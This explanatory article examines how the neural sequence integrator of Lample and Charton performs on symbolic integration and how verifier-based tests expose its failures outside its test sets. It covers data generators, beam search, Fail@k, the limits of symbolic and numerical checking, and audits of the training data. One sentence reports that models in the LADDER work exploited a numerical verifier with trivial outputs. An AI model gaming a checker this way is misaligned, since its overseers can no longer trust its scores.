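# How sequence models trained on symbolic integration fail outside their test sets, and how verifier-based tests find the failures

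## Symbolic integration as a translation task

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. Since the late 1960s, computers have done this with rules and algorithms that mathematicians devised. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, instead trained a neural network on tens of millions of formulas paired with their integrals. They gave it no rules of calculus, and it produced the integral of a new formula much as translation software produces a French sentence from an English one. The network, now usually called the neural sequence integrator, solved nearly all the problems in its test sets. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the same trained network and found many failures on problems that differ only slightly from ones it solves. The way Lample and Charton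 built and tested the network partly explains how both results can hold.

### Why integrating is harder than differentiating

The derivative of a function gives the function's rate of change at every point. An indefinite integral of a function f is any function F whose derivative is f. The derivative of x² is 2x, so x² is an integral of 2x. So is x² + 7, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Textbooks therefore write the integral as x² + C, where C stands for any constant.

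Differentiation is mechanical. Each way of building a formula (adding, multiplying, dividing, putting one function inside another) has its own rule, and applying the rules from the outside of the formula inwards gives the derivative. An elementary function is one built from constants, x, arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses, and its derivative is elementary too.

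Integration has simple rules for sums and constant factors, but none that covers every product or every nested function. Students learn techniques that each work on some problems, such as integration by parts and change of variable, and have to guess which one to try. Some functions, such as exp(x²), have no elementary integral, even though the similar function 2x·exp(x²) has the integral exp(x²). Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, described the task as "a search in an enormous and strange state space" for something that usually does not exist, in a remark quoted in the review slides *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2020). The Risch algorithm of 1970 is a general procedure for integration, but Lample and Charton note that its full description takes more than 100 pages and that no mathematical software had fully implemented it when they wrote.

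Lample and Charton tried a neural network because integration can involve pattern recognition. For example, any function of the form y·y′/√(y² + 1), where y is a formula and y′ its derivative, has √(y² + 1) as an integral. A student can spot this pattern immediately when y is short, but a long y spreads it over many symbols. They wanted to know whether a network could still recognize it.

### From a formula to a sequence of symbols

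A formula has the structure of a tree, with operators and functions as internal nodes and numbers and variables as leaves. In 30·cos(39x), the outermost operation, multiplication, is at the top of the tree, with 30 on its left branch and cosine on its right. Below the cosine is a second multiplication, of 39 and x. The tree needs no brackets because its shape fixes the order of operations.

A network designed for translation takes a string of symbols as input. To turn a tree into a string, Lample and Charton used prefix notation, in which every operator comes before the things it applies to: 2 + 3 becomes + 2 3. An integer takes up several symbols, a sign and then its decimal digits. Written this way, 30·cos(39x) consists of ten symbols, or tokens:

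| Position | Token | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | multiplies the two expressions that follow |
| 2 | + | sign of the first integer |
| 3 | 3 | first digit of 30 |
| 4 | 0 | second digit of 30 |
| 5 | cos | applies to the expression that follows |
| 6 | × | multiplies the two expressions that follow |
| 7 | + | sign of the second integer |
| 8 | 3 | first digit of 39 |
| 9 | 9 | second digit of 39 |
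| 10 | x | the variable |

The correct answer is (10/13)·sin(39x), which is written × / + 1 0 + 1 3 sin × + 3 9 x in the same notation. Much of it is a copy of the input with cos changed to sin. But the fraction is 30/39 in lowest terms, so the network has to produce the digits of 10 and 13, two numbers that don't appear in the problem.

A few conventions give each formula exactly one sequence. A sum of three terms groups to the right, so 2 + 3 + 5 becomes + 2 + 3 5. The expression −x becomes −1 times x. Different formulas with the same value, such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, keep different sequences. According to the notes in Lample and Charton's code repository for *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2020), the program poses each integration problem as an equation, y′ − f = 0 with y unknown, so a few more tokens come before those of f.

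Prefix notation is compact, but it can put an operator far from its second operand. The first multiplication sign in the table is four places from the cosine it multiplies, and in a long formula the gap can be dozens of tokens. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, report that Kubota and colleagues judged the notation a poor fit for this type of network for this reason, and got better results with an older type, the LSTM.

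### Three ways to make training pairs

No collection of solved integrals is nearly large enough to train such a network, so Lample and Charton wrote programs to generate the training data. All three of their methods start from random formulas. Naive random generation favours deep trees over broad ones, so they wrote a sampling algorithm that makes every tree shape of a given size equally likely.

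Forward generation (FWD) generates a random function and integrates it with SymPy, a computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas exactly). Given x(x + 4)/(x + 2), SymPy returns x²/2 + 2x − 4·log(x + 2), and the two formulas become a training pair. If SymPy finds no integral, FWD discards the function. The method is slow and can only produce problems that existing software can solve.

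Backward generation (BWD) differentiates a random function, then uses the derivative as the problem and the original function as the solution. For example, the function x·tan²(x) has the derivative tan²(x) + 2x·tan(x)/cos²(x). Differentiation always succeeds and takes very little time even on large formulas, so the method produces millions of pairs. Facebook AI's announcement of the work, *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020), describes this as an example of a trapdoor problem, which is easy in one direction and hard in the other.

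BWD has trouble with some quite ordinary problems. The integral of x³·sin(x) is −x³·cos(x) + 3x²·sin(x) + 6x·cos(x) − 6·sin(x), which Lample and Charton count as 15 operators, and a random generator will hardly ever land on exactly that combination. They filled the gap with a third method, IBP, named after integration by parts. The rule is

∫ F·g = F·G − ∫ f·G,

where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. The generator draws F and G at random and looks up whether the training set already holds an integral for f·G. Take F = x and G = sin(x), so that f = 1 and g = cos(x). Then f·G is just sin(x). If the set already contains its integral, −cos(x), the rule gives x·sin(x) + cos(x) as the integral of x·cos(x). The new pair joins the set, and later draws can build on it. In this way the generator reaches functions like x¹⁰·sin(x) without any call to SymPy's integrator.

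The paper's training sets held 20 million FWD pairs, 40 million BWD pairs and 20 million IBP pairs. The sets Lample and Charton later released are larger, with 45, 88 and 23 million pairs respectively. Before training, Lample and Charton simplified the formulas, so that x + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 became x + 5, and removed invalid ones such as log(0). BWD tends to pair long problems with short solutions and FWD does the opposite, which matters a good deal when interpreting the test scores.

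The random formulas had up to 15 internal nodes. A leaf could be x or any integer from −5 to 5 except 0, which makes 11 choices. An internal node could be one of four binary operators (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division) or one of 15 unary functions: the exponential, the logarithm, the square root, the sine, cosine and tangent, their hyperbolic counterparts, and the inverses of those six. These limits apply to the formula the generator first draws. Differentiating or integrating it can produce a much longer formula, up to a cap of 512 tokens, with much larger numbers.

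This small vocabulary produces a very large number of formulas. There are 11 formulas with no operator, 649 with one (15 × 11 with a unary function, 4 × 11 × 11 with a binary operator), and 66,847 with two. Lample and Charton put the total for 15 operators at about 10³⁴, compared with about 4 × 10⁷ training examples. The network could have stored only a tiny fraction of these formulas, so its success on new problems cannot come from having seen each exact problem before. It might still come from having seen very similar ones, which the number of formulas alone does not rule out.

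### The network and its training

The network is a transformer, an architecture developed for machine translation and now used in large language models. Its encoder represents each token of the problem as a list of numbers and revises these lists through six layers. In each layer, eight "attention heads" mix information from the other tokens into each list, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. Its decoder then produces the solution one token at a time. Lample and Charton give the length of each list, called the model's dimension, as 512 and say that larger models did no better. However, the commands in their code repository set the dimension to 1024, even in an example that reloads a released model, so the released networks may well have a larger dimension than the one in the paper.

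At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem x and the part of the solution that already exists. The probability of a complete solution y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_(T−1), x).

Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the network's parameters, the millions of numbers inside it, to maximize the sum of log p(y | x) over all training pairs. This raises the probability, token by token, of the one solution recorded for each problem. The objective doesn't use calculus to check solutions, so a correct solution in a different form gets no more credit than a wrong one.

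### Beam search

A trained network outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding procedure turns them into an answer. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, while the most probable sequence starting with B has probability 0.36.

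Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partial sequences at once. At each step it extends every sequence by every possible token, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the best (the beam width). With a width of two, it finds the better sequence in the example above. Lample and Charton used widths of 1 (equivalent to greedy decoding), 10 and 50. They divided the logarithm of each sequence's probability by the sequence's length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which would otherwise favor short answers.

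The network outputs a ranked list of candidates. Lample and Charton differentiated each candidate, compared the result with the problem, and counted the problem as solved if any candidate passed. Welleck and colleagues call this setting search-and-verify. The scoring is generous because, at a beam width of 10, the network gets full credit for a problem even if nine of its ten answers are wrong. Anyone using the network this way would also need the checking program.

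### The results of 2019

With ten candidates per problem, the released network trained on all three kinds of data solved 95.6% of the FWD test problems, 99.5% of the BWD problems and 99.6% of the IBP problems. Welleck and colleagues tested this network, so these are the figures to compare with their results. The paper's version, trained on slightly different data, scored 93.4%, 99.3% and 99.4% with ten candidates, and 89.1%, 98.1% and 97.2% with only its first candidate.

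The comparison with commercial software drew public attention. Lample and Charton ran the 2019 versions of Mathematica, Maple and Matlab on 500 problems from the BWD test set, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem for Mathematica.

| System | Solved, of 500 BWD problems |
|---|---|
| Matlab | 65.2% |
| Maple | 67.4% |
| Mathematica, 30 seconds | 84.0% |
| Neural sequence integrator, 1 candidate | 98.4% |
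| Neural sequence integrator, 10 candidates | 99.6% |

The time limit explains little of the gap. In an appendix, Lample and Charton report Mathematica's timeouts separately from its other failures. Mathematica solved 77.8% of the problems with a five-second limit and 84.6% with a three-minute limit. At three minutes it was still running on only 1.6% of them, so unlimited time could have raised its score to at most 86.2%. Shafiq and colleagues object that the comparison lumps timeouts together with other failures, but this is true only of the headline figures.

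The choice of problems is the weaker point. Lample and Charton left out FWD problems because a computer algebra system had solved every one of them already, and that left a test made entirely by differentiating random functions, which was also how much of the network's training data came about. One of their showpieces is

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1),

whose integral is arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The network found it, and Mathematica and Matlab did not. But the long polynomial is only 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)² multiplied out, and once Lample and Charton wrote it in that form Mathematica solved the problem too. The network deserves credit for seeing through the expansion. Still, problems with this kind of disguise are far more common in a BWD test set than in a textbook.

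Facebook AI publicly claimed that the system worked "with significantly more speed and accuracy" than the traditional programs, and compared its 99.7% accuracy with Mathematica's 84% on what it called the same problems. The 99.7% comes from the full BWD test set of 5,000 problems; on the 500 that Mathematica attempted, the system scored 99.6%. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive as far as it went, but stressed that it held for one particular test set and that the system handles only a limited part of what Mathematica can do. Specialists have not since replaced their algorithms with such networks. Shafiq and colleagues credit Lample and Charton with starting the work in which a network computes the result directly, but observe that most research instead uses machine learning to guide exact algorithms, because users of computer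 algebra want answers that are certain to be correct.

### What a test score leaves open

The test problems were new to the network, but they came from the same generators as the training problems. Machine-learning researchers call such problems in-distribution. The generators' settings determine the distribution. In the repository's sample command for BWD data, for instance, a leaf is x three times out of four, and addition and multiplication each come up twice as often as division. Out-of-distribution problems come from a different process, one that produces problems the training generators rarely or never made, such as formulas with 30 operators or coefficients in the thousands.

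A high in-distribution score is good evidence that a model will solve further problems from the same generator, but much weaker evidence of systematic generalisation, which means applying a rule to every case it covers, whether or not similar cases were in the training data. The question of whether networks generalise in this way came out of experiments with artificial languages, notably Lake and Baroni's in 2018, in which similar networks often learned patterns peculiar to their training data and failed on combinations outside it.

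Integration is a good place to ask the question again because its rules have no exceptions. The integral of a constant k is kx + C for every k, so a solver that knows the rule can integrate 7 and 7,000 equally well. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a solver that can integrate x² and cos(x), and can add, should be able to integrate x² + cos(x). If it fails, the cause can't be an exception to the rule, as it might be with an irregular English verb.

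Integrals are also easier to mark than translations. Translation researchers usually score a system by its word overlap with a human translator's version, and Lample and Charton point out that a better overlap score often fails to match what human judges prefer. An integral can be checked without a reference answer, because a program can differentiate the network's answer and compare the result with the problem. A researcher can therefore test the network on any formula that has an elementary integral, even if nobody has ever written down a solution.

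## Checking an answer by differentiating it

Researchers call a program that checks answers this way a verifier. Like Lample and Charton, Welleck and colleagues built their verifier on SymPy, so the failure rates they report depend on how well SymPy detects when two formulas are equal.

### The steps of the check

The network outputs a sequence of tokens, so the verifier first parses it to rebuild the expression tree. Parsing can fail because nothing in the decoding procedure prevents the network from producing an invalid sequence, such as the prefix expression + 2 × 3, in which the multiplication sign has only one operand. Lample and Charton found that the network almost always produced valid formulas, and they counted the rest as wrong. The verifier then differentiates the formula, subtracts the integrand from the derivative, and simplifies the difference with SymPy. The answer passes if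 the difference simplifies to 0.

One of the simplest problems Welleck and colleagues posed was the constant −104, whose integral is −104x. The network's top answer was

x² + 2x − (x + 25)².

The derivative of the network's answer is 2x + 2 − 2(x + 25). Subtracting the integrand, −104, gives 2x + 2 − 2(x + 25) + 104, which simplifies to 56. The verifier rejects the answer because this difference is not 0. The mistake is easier to see after multiplying out the answer, which gives −48x − 625. Its derivative is −48, but it should be −104. The constant −625 doesn't affect the result because its derivative is 0. For the neighboring problem, −103, the network's answer simplifies to −103x, and the difference is 0.

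### Why a stored answer is a poor standard

If a test compared the network's output with one stored answer per problem instead of differentiating it, it could reject correct answers, because a function's integrals can take very different forms. For example, sin(x)·cos(x) has the integrals sin²(x)/2, −cos²(x)/2 and −cos(2x)/4. A program that compared symbols would accept one of these and reject the other two. Checking whether the difference between the output and the stored answer simplifies to 0 wouldn't fix this, because sin²(x)/2 and −cos²(x)/2 differ by 1/2. Differentiation removes the constant, so all three pass.

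The network varies its answers in this way. Lample and Charton also trained networks on differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its own derivatives, and checked the answers by substituting them into the equation. For one equation, the network's top ten candidates were all valid but all written differently, so comparing them with a stored answer would have matched at most one.

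Differentiation can also check an answer from any source, so researchers can pool the answers of several networks and keep any that passes. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) describes such a system, with eight models that read and write formulas in different notations. It reports that the pool answered 99.79% of problems correctly, compared with 98.30% for Mathematica. A problem counts as solved if any of the eight answers is correct, as with the ten candidates of a single network.

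### Fail@k

Welleck and colleagues summarize the verdicts with a number they call Fail@k, the share of problems for which none of the network's top k answers passes the verifier. For a problem q, let m_k(q) be 0 if at least one of the top k answers passes and 1 if none does. For a set of N problems,

Fail@k = (m_k(q₁) + m_k(q₂) + … + m_k(q_N)) / N.

Suppose a network gives these ranked answers to five problems (an invented example, with a tick on every answer that passes):

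| Problem | 1st answer | 2nd answer | 3rd answer | m₁ | m₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | x² ✓ | 2x² | x² + 1 ✓ | 0 | 0 |
| 1/x | log(x) ✓ | −1/x² | 1/x | 0 | 0 |
| cos(3x) | sin(3x) | sin(3x)/3 ✓ | 3·sin(3x) | 1 | 0 |
| x⁴ | x⁵/4 | x⁵ | x⁵/5 ✓ | 1 | 0 |
| exp(5x) | exp(5x) | 5·exp(5x) | exp(5x)/4 | 1 | 1 |

For this network, Fail@1 is 3/5, or 60%, and Fail@3 is 1/5, or 20%. Fail@1 is the failure rate for someone who trusts the top answer, and Fail@3 is the rate for someone who uses search-and-verify with three candidates. Generating the extra candidates takes more computing time, and the network still ranks a wrong answer first on three of the five problems.

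The number of candidate answers a network is allowed can greatly change its score. On second-order differential equations, Lample and Charton's network solved 43.0% of the test problems with one candidate, 73.0% with ten and 81.2% with fifty. One could fairly report its failure rate as 57.0% or 18.8%.

For a fixed list of answers, Fail@k cannot rise as k grows. This isn't guaranteed between the published Fail@10 and Fail@50 figures, because Welleck and colleagues used a beam width of 10 for Fail@1 and Fail@10 but a width of 50 for Fail@50. A wider beam can replace a correct answer on the list with a wrong one that has higher probability. Lample and Charton mention this possibility, although a wider beam always helped in their tests.

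### Missed simplifications and timeouts

If SymPy reduces the difference to 0 by valid algebra, the answer is correct. If it gets any other result, either the answer is wrong or SymPy has missed a simplification. The symbolic check is therefore much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

Formulas that equal zero but don't look like it are easy to find. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the example arcsin(4/5) + arctan(7) − 3π/4, which the Wolfram Language (the language of Mathematica) doesn't reduce to 0 until the user calls one of its stronger simplifiers. SymPy has similar gaps. In one of the differences that Welleck and colleagues print, 136^x and exp(x·log(136)) appear as separate terms, although they are the same function. The network's answer was wrong regardless, by a factor of log(136), but a correct answer containing exp might have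 failed the check just because of its form.

Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that SymPy may fail to recognize a correct answer, but argue that an answer nobody can feasibly verify is, for practical purposes, incorrect. That is reasonable for judging how useful the network is to someone with a verifier, but less convincing for judging what the network has learned, since a correct answer would then count as evidence of ignorance. Anyone can confirm a real failure by finding one point where the answer's derivative differs from the original function. For 13·cos(83x), the network answered sin(83x)/17, whose derivative at x = 0 is 83/17, or about 4.9, while the original function equals 13 there, a difference that no missed simplification could explain.

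To make such errors rarer, they also simplified the derivative and the problem separately before subtracting, which tended to reduce the number of timeouts. They left out every problem that contained a hyperbolic function, such as sinh or cosh, because they found SymPy weak on them. Hyperbolic functions and their inverses make up six of the 15 unary functions in the network's vocabulary, so the results give little evidence about a fair part of what Lample and Charton trained it to do.

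SymPy can also run for a very long time on a difficult difference, so a verifier needs a time limit and a rule for scoring answers that exceed it. Welleck and colleagues counted a timeout as a correct answer. If 70 of 100 problems pass, 20 fail and 10 time out, their rule gives a failure rate of 20%, while counting timeouts as failures would give 30%. Their rule can make the failure rate too low but not too high, which is the safer direction for a paper whose main claim is that the network fails often.

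The bias probably grows with k, because each additional candidate is another chance for a timeout to count as a correct answer. When they tested sums of validation problems with 50 candidates, they saw abnormally many timeouts and, in this case only, stopped counting them as correct. The Fail@50 figures for those sums therefore use a stricter criterion than the Fail@10 figures beside them, so the drop from Fail@10 to Fail@50 understates how much the extra candidates helped.

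Lample and Charton instead counted Mathematica's timeouts as failures when they compared it with their network, so both papers use the rule that favors the network. *1.6 Verification*, a page from a large set of integration tests for computer algebra systems, describes a third rule. The tests limit verification to three minutes and mark any integral that doesn't pass as needing further investigation, since it could still be correct. This rule is the most informative of the three, but it doesn't produce a single failure rate.

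### Richardson's theorem

A better simplifier would make fewer mistakes, but no simplifier can avoid them all. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether the formula equals zero for all x. The class contains every formula that can be built from the rational numbers, π, log(2) and x by adding, subtracting, multiplying, and taking sines, exponentials and absolute values.

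The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This lets a formula about real numbers encode a question about whole numbers, such as whether an equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can decide for every equation. Richardson used this encoding to show that no algorithm can decide, for every formula g in the class, whether g ever drops below zero. The formula |g| − g is 0 where g is zero or positive and −2g where g is negative, so it is zero everywhere exactly when g never drops below zero. Therefore, no algorithm can always tell whether such a formula is zero everywhere, because it would also decide whether g ever drops below zero.

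The theorem applies to the formulas that the neural sequence integrator takes as input and produces. The integrator's vocabulary has no symbol for absolute value, but √(g²) equals |g| for real g, and 4·arctan(1) equals π. So no verifier for this vocabulary can always finish and always be right. It has to reject some correct answers, accept some wrong ones, or leave some cases undecided.

This theorem limits what one program can do across an infinite class of formulas, but it doesn't make any particular answer impossible to check. The SymPy tutorial cites it as the reason the library's simplifier can't be infallible, but adds that the method works quite well for most common expressions. Some narrower classes have perfect tests. For example, a program can decide whether a polynomial is zero by multiplying it out and checking whether every coefficient is zero. The network's answer to −104 is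 therefore certainly wrong, as are all its other rejected answers where both the problem and the answer are polynomials.

### Comparing numbers instead of formulas

A numerical verifier evaluates both sides at sample points and compares the values. SymPy's equals method is of this kind, and the SymPy tutorial uses it to confirm that cos²(x) − sin²(x) equals cos(2x). A clear difference at one point proves that two formulas are not the same, but formulas that agree at many points may still differ elsewhere. A numerical verifier therefore tends to err by accepting unequal formulas, the opposite of the symbolic check's usual error. Meurer, in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, a mailing-list discussion, warns for this reason that a verdict of "equal" from the method could be wrong. Wolfram's documentation gives a similar warning about *PossibleZeroQ*, a function that combines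 basic symbolic and numerical tests for zero.

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) trained large language models on integration problems using a verifier that checks answers numerically instead of differentiating them. If F is an integral of f, then F(b) − F(a) must equal the area under f between a and b, which a computer can estimate directly. The verifier picks five random points between −10 and 10, places an interval of length 0.1 around each, and accepts F if the two quantities agree to within 1% on all five. If a point lands near a singularity, where the function's values grow without bound, the verifier draws a new one. Each attempt is limited to two seconds, and after three retries the verifier marks the answer as unverifiable. Simonds and Yoshiyama say that the method may not be fully accurate, and they had to add filters against models that exploited it with trivial outputs. They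 say they chose it because it also works on problems for which no symbolic solver exists.

A numerical check with a 1% tolerance can accept a wrong answer. For 2x⁴² + 22, the network that Welleck and colleagues tested answered 2x(x⁴² + 469)/43. Its derivative is 2x⁴² + 938/43, where the constant is about 21.81 instead of 22. The relative error is at most 0.85% for any x, so the wrong answer would pass on every interval the numerical verifier could draw. SymPy finds that the derivative differs from the integrand by exactly −8/43 and rejects the answer. A tighter tolerance would catch this answer but would also reject some correct ones because of rounding.

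The choice of sample points also causes errors. The function √(x²) equals x for positive x and −x for negative x, so x²/2 is an integral of it only on the positive side. If all five random points are positive, a 1 in 32 chance, the verifier accepts x²/2 as a full answer. Symbolic programs have a similar problem, because simplifying √(x²) to x is valid only if x can be assumed not to be negative. Wolfram's documentation includes a formula that is identically zero when x has a positive real part and not otherwise.

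Numerical checks can also reject correct answers. The usual textbook integral of 1/x is log(x), which has no real value for negative x, so a program restricted to real numbers can't evaluate it on half of the range from −10 to 10. Large exponents can also cause overflow. Welleck and colleagues posed the problem x⁷⁶⁴, which at x = 3 is already far above the largest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can hold, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Roughly three quarters of the points between −10 and 10 would overflow, and the verifier would have to draw new ones.

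The two methods tend to err in opposite directions, so it makes sense to use both. SymPy's *Development Tips* suggest trying the simplifier first and turning to the numerical method if a difference looks like zero but won't reduce to it. A clear nonzero value then confirms the rejection, while values that stay close to zero suggest that the difference is zero and the simplifier failed to show it. Welleck and colleagues used only SymPy's simplifier, but they released all of the network's predictions and suggested that later work could check them with other software.

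### Correct answers and complete answers

Substituting an answer into a problem shows whether it is correct, but not whether other answers exist. For the equation x² = 9, the answer 3 passes, but the check doesn't reveal that −3 is also a solution. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot and argues that it affects every verifier that works by substitution or sampling, however accurate it is on the answers it receives. Yin describes the paper as mainly conceptual, with modest experiments, and grants that researchers in program verification have long distinguished correctness from completeness. The distinction is still useful here because the blind spot matters less for integration.

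If F and G both have the derivative f on an interval, then F − G has the derivative 0 there, so it is constant. Once a verifier has accepted F, every other integral of f on that interval is therefore F + C for some constant C. Substituting an answer into a differential equation, however, doesn't show that the answer covers every solution. The equation y″ − y = 0 has the general solution c₁·exp(x) + c₂·exp(−x), with two free constants, but exp(x) alone passes the substitution test, and so does the constant 0. A network could score well on such a test with incomplete answers.

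The argument holds only on a single unbroken interval. The function 1/x is undefined at 0, and its integral can have one constant for negative x and a different one for positive x, so log|x| + C doesn't cover every integral. This doesn't affect a test that requires only one correct integral.

A more serious gap is that a verifier can't show that a problem has no elementary integral. It can reject every formula the network proposes, but a correct one may still exist. Richardson's theorem extends to this question as well, so no algorithm can always decide whether a formula in the class he considered has an integral within that class. A tester who makes up new problems may therefore include some that can't be solved in the network's vocabulary, and Fail@k counts these the same way as problems the network should have solved.

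## Audits of the training and test data

Some weaknesses of the neural sequence integrator can be found by examining the formulas in its training and test sets, without giving it new problems. Davis looked for them in his December 2019 review. He trained no network and ran no tests. Instead, he argued about what the three generators can and cannot produce, using figures from Lample and Charton's tables and one fact that Charton told him. Other researchers later measured some of what he had argued.

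### Missing kinds of problem

The function sin²(exp(exp(x))) + cos²(exp(exp(x))) equals 1 for every x, so its integral is x. Davis argues that BWD and IBP can never produce such a problem, and that FWD would need an extremely lucky draw. Even a lucky draw would not have helped, because Lample and Charton simplified their formulas. One of their examples is replacing cos²(x) + sin²(x) with 1, so the function would have entered the training set as the constant 1. Charton told Davis that the program could not have solved problems of this kind because it doesn't simplify a problem before passing it to the network, but he was not reporting a test result. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) repeats the example and makes the same prediction.

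Davis doesn't regard this as a serious flaw in the method. He suggests running a simplifier on every problem first, or adding training examples from an "uglifier" that turns simple formulas into complicated equivalents.

The data also lacks letters that stand for unknown constants. Calculus students learn that 1/(x² + a²) has the integral arctan(x/a)/a, but the generators use only x and integers as leaves. Davis considers it essentially certain that the network can't handle this problem, and his reasoning seems sound. The gap persisted after the 2019 work. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes training on formulas from six generators, including Lample and Charton's three, and testing on the Maple test suite, which Maple's developers use to check their software. None of the training formulas had symbolic coefficients, so the researchers replaced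 every such coefficient in the suite with a placeholder. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) reports that the suite grew partly out of users' feature requests and bug reports, so its problems with symbolic coefficients are probably ones that people want solved.

Davis overstates when he writes that the network's solutions contain no constants except the integers from −5 to 5. That limit applies to the random draw, and simplification can combine small integers into larger ones. The showpiece solution, arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²), contains a 14.

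Davis also objects that Mathematica had to search a larger space of answers than the network did, because its answers can include special functions, which have standard names but no elementary formula. For example, it can integrate log(1 − x)/x by using a special function called the polylogarithm. Lample and Charton built every test problem to have an elementary solution and counted any answer containing a special function as a failure. Davis calls the network's advantage on differential equations entirely unfair, because many of the special functions that solve them take two arguments and greatly enlarge the search. He expects the effect on integration to be small, but nobody measured the effect on either task.

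Two of Davis's other suggestions would be easy to test. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a given program will probably always write them in the same order. A network trained only on this order might do worse on the other five, since it receives a·b and b·a as different sequences. Davis also says that the generators won't add a typical FWD problem to a typical BWD problem, though BWD could very rarely draw the right sum by chance.

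### Problems with no elementary integral

The network always outputs a formula. Davis observes that a small change to a BWD problem almost certainly produces a function with no elementary integral, in which case the network's answer must be wrong. He argues that on random, very complicated functions the network would nearly always be wrong, while Mathematica would presumably return no answer or time out. Mathematica would then be the better choice for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

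All three generators keep only problems with known solutions, so the network was never trained on an unsolvable problem. It can't report that a problem is unsolvable because it has no symbol for doing so.

Davis's argument is strongest against the network used alone. With a verifier, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one, but still can't tell whether an elementary integral exists. Davis anticipates the use of a verifier and objects that checking answers requires a very good simplifier, though a weak simplifier mainly makes it harder to confirm correct answers, not to reject wrong ones. Later researchers have included unsolvable problems in their tests. The test set in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* has 20,000 non-elementary integrands alongside 50,000 elementary ones, although the models there rank integration algorithms rather than write integrals.

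### The lengths of problems and solutions

Lample and Charton published the lengths of their formulas in tokens. Barket and colleagues later took 10,000 pairs from each released test set and counted those in which the problem and the solution differ by fewer than 10 tokens.

| Generator | Problem, mean ± standard deviation | Longest problem | Solution, mean ± standard deviation | Longest solution | Pairs differing by fewer than 10 tokens |
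|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWD | 18.9 ± 6.9 | 69 | 49.6 ± 48.3 | 508 | 29% |
| BWD | 70.2 ± 47.8 | 450 | 21.3 ± 8.3 | 75 | 9% |
| IBP | 17.5 ± 9.1 | 226 | 26.4 ± 11.3 | 206 | 65% |

BWD draws the solution at random, so the solution is short. Differentiation then lengthens it. The derivative of sin(g) is cos(g)·g′, which contains all of g again as well as its derivative, and the product rule writes each factor twice. Davis gives the example sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), whose derivative is

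cos(sin(sin(sin(x)))) · cos(sin(sin(x))) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(x).

In prefix notation, sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) has 5 tokens and its derivative has 17. With ten nested sines, the function has 11 tokens and its derivative has 74. Davis argues that the derivative of a formula of size n usually has length at least on the order of n², unless the formula consists largely of additions and subtractions. Derivatives of sums grow more slowly because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

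FWD draws the problem at random, so the problem is short, and its integral is often longer. For example, x³·log(x²)⁴ is a single product, but the integral that Lample and Charton print for it has five terms. FWD also discards formulas without an elementary integral. This keeps the problems short because, as Barket and colleagues note, random formulas are especially unlikely to have one if they are long or contain a denominator.

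IBP can use a sampled pair F and G only if the training set already contains an integral for f·G. Short products are more likely to be there already, which presumably keeps both problems and solutions short. In their main text, Lample and Charton group IBP with FWD as a source of short problems and long solutions, but in their appendix they claim that IBP leaves the average length unchanged. By their figures, the average IBP solution is about 50% longer than the average IBP problem.

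Lample and Charton discuss the length bias themselves, and Davis took his figures from them, so Shafiq and colleagues are not quite right to credit Davis with first pointing it out. Their description of the dataset as omitting pairs of roughly equal length is also not quite right. If the training sets resemble the test sets that Barket and colleagues sampled, about 23% of the released training pairs, or some 36 million, differ in length by fewer than 10 tokens.

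However, most of those pairs are short, and the data has almost no pairs in which both formulas are long. No FWD problem exceeds 69 tokens and no BWD solution exceeds 75, so a pair whose problem and solution both exceed 75 tokens can come only from IBP. An IBP problem of that length would be more than six standard deviations above the mean.

Davis concludes that the comparison with Mathematica showed only that, given a very long expression that happens to have a much shorter integral, the network is "awfully good at finding it". He adds that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritize such problems. He may overstate how long the problems were. He infers from the mean and standard deviation that a large fraction had around 120 tokens, but if the lengths followed a bell curve, only about 15% would exceed 120.

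### Training on one generator and testing on another

A bias in the data matters only if the network learns it. Lample and Charton tested whether this happens by training four networks on different combinations of data and running each on all three test sets. The cells give the percentage of problems solved with 1, 10 and 50 candidates.

| Test set | Trained on FWD | Trained on BWD | Trained on BWD and IBP | Trained on all three |
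|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWD | 93.6 / 95.6 / 96.2 | 18.9 / 24.6 / 27.5 | 41.6 / 54.9 / 56.1 | 89.1 / 93.4 / 94.3 |
| BWD | 10.9 / 13.9 / 17.2 | 98.4 / 99.4 / 99.7 | 98.2 / 99.4 / 99.7 | 98.1 / 99.3 / 99.7 |
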